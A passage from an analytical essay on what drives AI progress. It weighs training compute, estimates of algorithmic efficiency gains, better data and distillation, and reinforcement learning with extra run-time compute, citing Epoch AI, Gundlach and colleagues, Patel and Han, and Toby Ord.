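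xAI's Grok 4 is evidence that compute isn't sufficient either. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the largest known run, but Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers think that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements in which its rivals had invested.

A defender of scale can reply that the final training run is only part of the compute that goes into a model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figures imply that the final training run for GPT-4.5 cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Much of the rest of the $5 billion went on experiments, which developers use to find better algorithms. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's research and development spending to reach about $9 billion in 2025, so if experiments count,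 GPT-5 probably needed more compute than GPT-4.5.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms. They derive that growth in METR's time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, which would make compute the underlying cause of most progress, including GPT-5's. But the model assumes that software can't keep improving itself without more compute. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from others, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The model also broadens the hypothesis from training compute to all the compute a developer has.

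Growth in training compute probably does not explain the acceleration that Epoch AI's index shows from 2024. Compute for the largest training runs has grown at a steady rate of about fivefold a year since 2020, and compute for the most capable models grew more slowly. METR likewise concluded that growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's more recent acceleration.

### Hooker's case that scaling is losing force

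Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, goes further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. Much of her evidence comes from small models that beat much larger ones. Dubach (2026) gives two of her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*: Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to Hugging Face's leaderboard and found that such results were part of a systematic trend.

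The examples weaken the case for compute less than they seem to. A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough data. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's figures, nearly as much as the 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> used for Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. The examples also compare newer models with older ones that were no longer at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues, who used the same leaderboard, also found enormous efficiency gains below the frontier.

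If scaling were becoming less effective, a tenfold increase in compute should have produced smaller gains in later periods. Mertens and colleagues tested for this and found a slope of 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. The differences aren't statistically significant, so the test can't rule out a modest decline, but it provides no evidence of one up to March 2025.

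Hooker's stronger argument, in Dubach's summary, is that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining error, not performance on the tasks people care about. The 41-fold spread in efficiency within single companies supports her, since a developer who knows a model's training compute still knows fairly little about how it will score. Hooker has a commercial interest in the debate, because her start-up, Adaption Labs, is betting on smaller models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*.

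### Compute in the 2026 frontier models

There is no reliable public estimate of the training compute used for the leading models of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two models headed Epoch AI's index in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released more than a year earlier, as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 3, they would have reached about 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by November 2026. No run that large is publicly known, either because growth has slowed or because developers no longer release enough information to detect one.

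Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from a developer's chips, training time or spending. When those are unknown, Epoch AI has inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Where it could check these estimates, they were off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. They can't be used to test whether compute explains the scores, because the method already assumes that it does. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which include today's leading models, because their run-time compute also raises their scores.

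The chip shortage that constrained GPT-5 has eased. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about three weeks. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's is growing threefold. These totals don't show how much went into any one training run.

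In 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. A forecaster named You, however, did not expect another 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP pretraining run before 2027. OpenAI has not released the figures needed to check either forecast.

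## Better algorithms

Better algorithms could explain why GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 after what was probably a smaller training run. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year, and the best-known estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to about sixtyfold. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Growth in compute can also produce what looks like algorithmic progress.

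### What developers have improved

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the most important example. The LSTMs it replaced process a text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed summary of the earlier ones. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on all the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. During training it can also process every token of a passage at once, which makes better use of AI chips.

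A mixture-of-experts model splits part of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, selects eight of 256 experts for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses to process any one token.

Other improvements change how developers train the network rather than its design. One is the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights after each error. SGD uses one step size for all the weights, while Adam and its variant AdamW adapt the step to each weight. The Chinchilla rule, DeepMind's 2022 advice to increase parameters and data equally, only changes how developers divide their compute between the two. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues calculated that the rule reduced the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four.

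Some useful inventions save no training compute. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, had no effect on training compute, while the transformer was equivalent to using 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale. Most published rates of algorithmic progress also include gains that don't come from algorithms. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Software Progress* explicitly includes better data in its definition.

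### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two things. Frontier progress is the extra ability that better algorithms give the best models, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Catch-up can be faster, because followers can learn from the leader's outputs and know that the goal is achievable.

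The usual figure for algorithmic progress, about 3 times a year, comes from a 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an average for pretraining across the whole field, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI reported a later recalculation with updated data, which widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

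In their 2025 paper on the capability index, Ho and colleagues looked at frontier progress. In their equation C = k ln(F) + b, the quality of algorithms and data is b, so if b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

e<sup>Δb/k</sup>.

Among models that set capability records, b rose by about 0.30 a year. With k at 0.168, the average of the three Llama families, this gives a factor of about 6 a year. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the factor a lot, and the three families together are consistent with any factor from 1 to 50 a year. Tracking the most efficient models at each date, instead of the most capable, gives a factor of about 9.

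The paper's appendix shows that the estimate depends heavily on the method. Estimating k from all models at once gives only 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, but this probably overstates the effect of compute, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20 times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Aaron Scher wrote it for the governance team of MIRI, a research non-profit. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. The yearly fall in compute ranged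 from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was about 60-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 times | Pretraining across the field, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6 times (1 to 50) | Frontier progress |
| Scher, median | 16 times | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 |
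| Scher, weighted average | about 60 times | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 |

One weakness of the catch-up method is that each line starts with the first model in the dataset to reach a given level, however inefficient its training was. For a score of 45, that was xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI's o1 had reached that level earlier, but Scher left it out for lack of a good compute estimate. About a week after Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, although nobody had invented a much better algorithm in that week.

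Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the capability index paper, argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 times but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thought the estimates were too high, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and to use extra run-time compute, which the method does not account for. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. Scher's best guess is 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and he and Shah made similar forecasts for the following year.

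A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a high estimate of algorithmic progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. Some of its lead comes from being trained to reason at length before answering, but the two base models, without that training, were very close in ability.

For forecasts of the best models, the estimate of about 6 times a year is more relevant, although its range is wide. The figures of 16 and 60 times a year do not imply that the frontier moves that fast.

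### What the ablations found

Even the lower rates are hard to reconcile with what developers have visibly changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10-fold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but Epoch AI's newsletter essay points out that the two models don't look different enough for that.

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which algorithms had produced the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 regression. In ablations on a small transformer, they tried several learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a prediction error of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

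| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main step, not after | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Adjusts the weights | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals inside the network | 1.17 times |
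| Newer learning-rate schedule | Changes the step size during training | under 1.05 times |

The efficiency gains from individual changes since 2017 do not simply multiply. Multiplying the separate results for four of these changes predicted that reversing them together would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the team measured a factor of 1.33. The same is true of the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, where the measured gain was 7.9 times instead of the predicted 21.7. The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 times for the four changes and 5.9 times for the whole path.

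The team could not easily test mixture-of-experts, better data or better ways of splitting text into tokens at this size. Adding generous estimates for these three from other studies raised the total to about 76 times, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

### How compute growth can look like algorithmic progress

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

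prediction error = 1.9 + A × C<sup>−α</sup>.

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the error falls. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

With ten times the compute, the part of the error above 1.9 falls by 19% in the transformer and 14% in the LSTM. An LSTM would need about 24 times the compute to get the same 19% cut, so each time developers increase a transformer's compute tenfold, its advantage over an LSTM grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. An improvement like this, whose value changes with the size of the training run, is scale-dependent. By contrast, the older and newer transformers had similar exponents (0.089 and 0.093),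 so the changes since 2017 were worth roughly the same at every size tested.

Because of this growing advantage, transformers that differ only in training compute seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. The 2024 regression assumed that a year of progress multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Since later models used more compute, its estimate of yearly progress could include gains that came from running an existing design at a larger scale.

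The gain from the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale. According to the formula in the paper, using it instead of the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues saves almost no compute at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, but makes training about 3.4 times as efficient at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 7 times as efficient at 10<sup>23</sup>.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares in this table are calculated from their logarithms so that they add up to 100%.

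| Source of the gain by 2023 | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total, allowing for rounding | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, most of which built up between 2017 and 2023 as compute grew. The reconstructed total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold improvement each year since 2012, but it is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Developers with little compute gained much less. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would bring in ten years.

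### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were small, with final runs that took three days on eight V100 chips, which date from 2017. The LSTM runs stayed below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 depend on extrapolating a line across five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be between 485 and 35,860 times, even with the curves held to their measured values at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total.

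The LSTM's exponent is especially uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers. Better settings might have made the LSTM improve faster with size, which would have reduced the transformer's apparent advantage. The team also had to assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, although for many models outsiders don't know what the developers did.

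It is also unclear how well the 2024 regression separated the effects of scale from those of time. Its data include models of different sizes from the same years, which in principle helps. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents could change over time. These predicted unseen results almost as well as the main version, and the data were too noisy to show which was right.

The ablations cover only published methods up to 2023. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic listed more than a dozen newer techniques used in DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2, another Chinese model. One was Muon, an optimiser that the critic estimated gives about a twofold gain on its own. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques mattered but fell outside the period they were trying to explain.

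Scale dependence explains the most recent progress less well. Epoch AI noted in its February 2026 essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. The ablations give good reason to doubt that a steady stream of new algorithms produced the gains up to 2023, but they cannot show what caused later gains.

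### What the headline rates contain

Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, tries to sort the whole record in *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)*. He has never trained a language model himself and offers rough guesses, but he separates five kinds of progress that a single rate lumps together:

- Improvements to the core learning method, such as optimisers and mixture-of-experts. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes puts these at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
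- Methods that let models handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
- Engineering that gets more out of particular chips. Its gains have a ceiling, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its peak speed.
- Better data, including data from stronger models.
- New kinds of training and use, such as reasoning and image input, which add abilities instead of making old ones cheaper.

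As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, an open-source training program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. For about $73, nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. He did not test this split, and other splits would fit equally well. If it is roughly right, learning methods improved by only about a quarter each year.

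That is far below the estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that the rate had reached about 4 times a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, and adding more lowers this to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If engineers then restore the 60%, the company could record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also count all the new chips as extra compute. Published figures suggest that engineers have mostly offset this slowdown. One 2019 system ran at 30% of peak speed, and several large training runs since 2022 reached between 38% and 55%.

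Amodei may have meant only the current rate, which could be higher than the average since 2018. He gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fourfold gain came from new algorithms rather than data or engineering.

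## Better data and learning from other models

Two models with the same design and training compute can differ greatly in ability if one learned from carefully chosen text and the other from unfiltered web text. Most published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress include such gains from better data. In August 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

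Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents this as the best case for the view and relays two pieces of evidence. Developers have moved from barely processed web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. The spending shows that developers think data matter, but it doesn't show how much the data improve their models.

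### What developers do to the data

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, whose code mixes the text with menus, adverts and formatting. A program has to extract the text. A poor one leaves in scraps of menus or scrambles tables and formulas, and developers then use compute training the model to predict these errors.

After cleaning the text and removing duplicates, developers select the most useful documents, usually with a small classifier that can score billions of them with little compute. For DCLM, a public web corpus from 2024, researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise text resembling posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations and a collection of instructions with model answers. This worked better than more elaborate methods, including scoring by language models. The researchers had chosen these examples by testing candidates on benchmarks, so the benchmarks indirectly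 determined what counted as good text.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study with authors from Apple, explicitly selected pretraining data for its similarity to benchmark questions. The team ranked 10 million web documents by their similarity to training questions from ten benchmarks, then trained a classifier to recognize the top tenth and used it to filter the whole corpus. They trained more than 500 models with 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and found a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM's filter and 4.7 over unfiltered data. When they aimed the filter at 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten, so the method does more than prepare a model for the tests it targets.

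Developers can also have a model write training text, known as synthetic data. *Datasets for Large Language Models*, a February 2024 survey, still called pretraining corpora of this kind rare, citing the one for Phi-1, which learned partly from model-written Python material. Synthetic data work best where a computer can check them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model generates many mathematics problems and the developer keeps only those whose answers pass a check. Because checking an answer is easier than finding it, the remaining examples can be better than the model's usual output.

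Developers often save specialised data for the end of pretraining, when the model already has a broad grasp of language. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a paper on a set of Arabic AI systems, describes continuing the pretraining of an existing model in this way. One of the three data recipes combined curated text with educational web pages, about 70 billion tokens in all, roughly 45% Arabic, 45% English and 10% code. Another added translations alongside the originals. The developers kept the learning rate very low because large adjustments at this stage can make a model forget what it already knows. Prediction error fell fastest with the translations, but that doesn't show that the model learned most from them, since a sentence is easier to predict when its translation is next to it.

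In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. It can train on the teacher's written answers, which any customer can collect, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information, but getting them usually requires access to the model itself. Large developers routinely use their biggest models to train smaller, cheaper ones, and Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, a smaller company can effectively multiply its compute severalfold by training on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this.

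### A grid of recipes and corpora

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran the most direct test of Millidge's claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose one public training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network design, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and similar choices. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a filtered selection from scrapes of the whole web. Patel and Han trained a model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus.

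A regression on release dates can't separate the effect of newer recipes from that of newer corpora, because developers normally use each year's recipes with the same year's corpora. The grid pairs every recipe with every corpus, so experimenters can change only the corpus along a row or only the recipe down a column. They can also check whether a new recipe needs a new corpus to work well. Because they set the compute themselves, they avoid the selection problem that Whitfill found in observational studies.

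Each of the 49 models used 3.16 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. To calculate compute-equivalent gains, Patel and Han also trained models with budgets from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, these budgets correspond to about 30 million to 290 million parameters. They measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, because prediction error depends on the text and would have been a poor measure.

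| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The total in the last row is the yearly figure compounded over six years.

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from the recipe and the corpus are mostly independent, because adding one effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. Their compute figures suggest more overlap, since independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold and the combined gain is only 15-fold. If both separate gains apply from the 2019 starting point, data accounts for a 12-fold gain and the recipe for only 1.25-fold when the new corpus is introduced first. When the recipe is introduced first, it accounts for 3.7-fold and data for about 4-fold. Data's share of the combined gain is therefore between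 half and nine-tenths on a logarithmic scale, which still supports Millidge for models of this size.

The experiment probably understates how much algorithms have improved large models. Patel and Han point out that many new designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small models rarely have these problems. The result also depends on the choice of one recipe and one corpus to represent each year, and on the test, since benchmarks in coding or problem-solving would probably reward different data. Limited tuning makes the result less certain still, especially for the recipes.

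### Why another estimate gives data less credit

Gundlach and colleagues estimate from the literature that better data brought a gain of no more than 3 times, a figure they call highly uncertain. They based it on the DCLM researchers' own comparison of datasets at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The DCLM researchers claimed a tenfold gain for DCLM, but most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

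Much of the gap between 3 and 12 is probably due to the different periods covered. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain progress from 2012 to 2023, before DCLM or UltraFineWeb came out, and they accept that newer datasets could have a larger effect. At Patel and Han's average rate, data would have produced about a fivefold gain between 2019 and 2023. But the improvement was uneven. The Pile, a corpus that includes patents, computer code and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions.

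The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The Apple study's figures imply that DCLM's filter gives a gain of only about 2.2 times (4.7 ÷ 2.1) over unfiltered text from the same pool. Much of DCLM's claimed tenfold gain may therefore come from better extraction and cleaning, or from comparison with a weaker dataset.

The figures of 3 and 12 both come from benchmark scores, so the measure of success can't explain the difference between them. It does affect how much of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 could come from data. They measured progress by how well models predicted two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. Training data that makes a model better at science questions may hardly improve those predictions, so data could explain little of the 22,000-fold gain but much of what models have learned to do. In a LessWrong discussion,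 *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, a co-author of the Gundlach study stressed that the study's figures concern prediction error and do not explain broader improvements in capability.

OpenAI's own records show how far the two measures can diverge. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives prediction errors on a private collection of text of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the figures, notes that the error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable over that time, which the commentary attributes to post-training and reasoning. Training data aimed at particular tasks could also have contributed, since it can improve performance on those tasks without improving predictions of general text. A change in how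 OpenAI splits text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison.

### Whether the gain lasts as models grow

Patel and Han's largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Strict filtering probably matters less at Grok 4's scale. In the Apple study, models trained with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP did best on the top 3% of the text, while the best share for 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP was about 30%, an extrapolation beyond the largest runs. Patel and Han suggest that large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much. Large models also need far more text, and after strict filtering they would have to train on the same documents dozens of times.

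Two studies of models that handle both images and text found large gains from data curation at equal training compute. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in data curation. After a correction for answer length, the models with curated data scored 17.55 percentage points higher on average, and the advantage grew with model size. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) also found higher accuracy with curated data at every size it tested, from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. These are small models, and the curated versions came from Datology, which sells data curation. The studies report gains in accuracy, which don't translate directly into compute-equivalent gains.

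Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, offer a reason why results on curation differ so much. Curation may accelerate learning, so that a model reaches the same performance with less data. It may also advance the model, so that it performs better than it would with any amount of uncurated data. They prove that curation can advance a model only by correcting a mismatch between the uncurated data and the target, meaning the material the developer will judge the model on.

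The tests used language models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. Where the training data already matched the target, five methods for adjusting the mix of seven sources produced average perplexities (a measure of prediction error) between 19.66 and 20.17. Giving every source an equal share produced 19.71. At the largest budgets, gains persisted only where the training data did not match the target.

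The compute-equivalent gain has no finite value if curation lets a model reach a score that no amount of extra compute on the uncurated data could match. A figure such as 12 therefore holds only for a particular test and level of performance. Benchmarks full of exam questions differ a lot from the average web page, so developers have a large mismatch to correct, and some of the resulting gain may come from preparing models for the tests.

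### The teacher's missing compute

The usual count of training compute leaves out the work of preparing the data. *DataOrchestra* (2026) estimates the cost of processing text with a language model as

compute = 2 × parameters × (tokens read + tokens written).

Suppose a cleaning model with 1 billion parameters reads 20 billion tokens and writes 20 billion tokens of cleaned text. This takes 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, more than the 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> needed to train a model with half a billion parameters on the cleaned text. The compute used for cleaning matters less if the developer trains many models on the same text.

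With distillation, counting only the student model's training compute leaves out much more, because it excludes the compute used to train the teacher and generate its text. In an invented example, a developer would need 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach a certain score by ordinary training. A student reaches the same score with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by learning from a trillion tokens written by a teacher model with 100 billion parameters. Training the teacher took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

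| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 30 times |
| Also writing the data | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 times |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.3 times |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.3 times |

Whether to count the teacher model's compute in a distilled model's total depends on the question. A follower that can use another developer's teacher saves most of the compute, so estimates of how fast rivals catch up can leave the teacher's compute out. A developer that has to train the teacher first saves compute only if it uses that teacher for enough students. An efficiency trend that includes distilled models but not their teachers' compute overstates the gains from better algorithms, because some of those gains came from that compute.

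*The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, cites how quickly followers catch up as evidence that data drive progress. It argues that followers can copy data through a product's public interface but can't copy training tricks that way. This evidence is suggestive at best, because tricks also spread through published papers and open models, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation explains all of the Chinese developers' catch-up. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast gains in efficiency, though how well they excluded them depends on what developers disclose about their training data.

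## Reinforcement learning and more computation at run time

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 receive extra reinforcement learning and generate many more tokens per question, so a higher score could come from the training, the longer reasoning, or the combination of the two.

### How training on checkable answers works

The developer starts with problems whose answers a computer can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which a program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to write a worked solution or grade the reasoning.

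In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt receives a score called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets +3.87, so a rare success strongly influences the weights.

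If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with this method, the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, where it has the most to learn. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Developers need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, and have to replace them as it improves.

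This training also tends to lengthen the reasoning. The reward depends on the final answer and usually carries no penalty for extra tokens. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its work or tries a second approach, training makes it do so more often. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) cut off overlong reasoning because its length could otherwise grow rapidly and destabilise training. When they raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better.

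### Comparing models at the same token budget

Two comparisons help separate the effects of RL and run-time compute. Running one finished model with different token budgets shows the effect of run-time compute, because the training stays fixed. Running the versions from before and after RL with the same token budget shows the effect of RL.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made both comparisons in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), using Epoch AI's benchmark data. He took Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumed that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI had switched off the newer model's separate reasoning and attributed about half the gain to RL. But even with that reasoning off, the newer model wrote answers about twice as long as the older one's. Ord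 corrected for this by using the newer model's trend line to estimate its performance at the older model's token count.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

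On MATH Level 5, answers with the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, so they cost about 30 times as much.

Ord concludes that most of the gain came from run-time compute, but the shares depend on the order in which he introduced the two causes. He measured the effect of RL at the short token budget and attributed the rest of the gain to run-time compute. His calculation lacks a measurement of how well the older model would have done with 30 times the tokens. If the older model could not have used them, RL alone would add 6 points on MATH Level 5, extra tokens alone would add nothing, and the other 28 points would need both. A Shapley division would then give run-time compute 14 of the 34 points, or 41%. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to use long reasoning productively. His figures are better evidence about how much compute the new ability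 requires than about how much each cause contributed.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* measures the combined effect of reinforcement learning and more computation at run time, without separating their contributions. On GPQA, MATH and Mock AIME, reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 over models of similar scale without reasoning.

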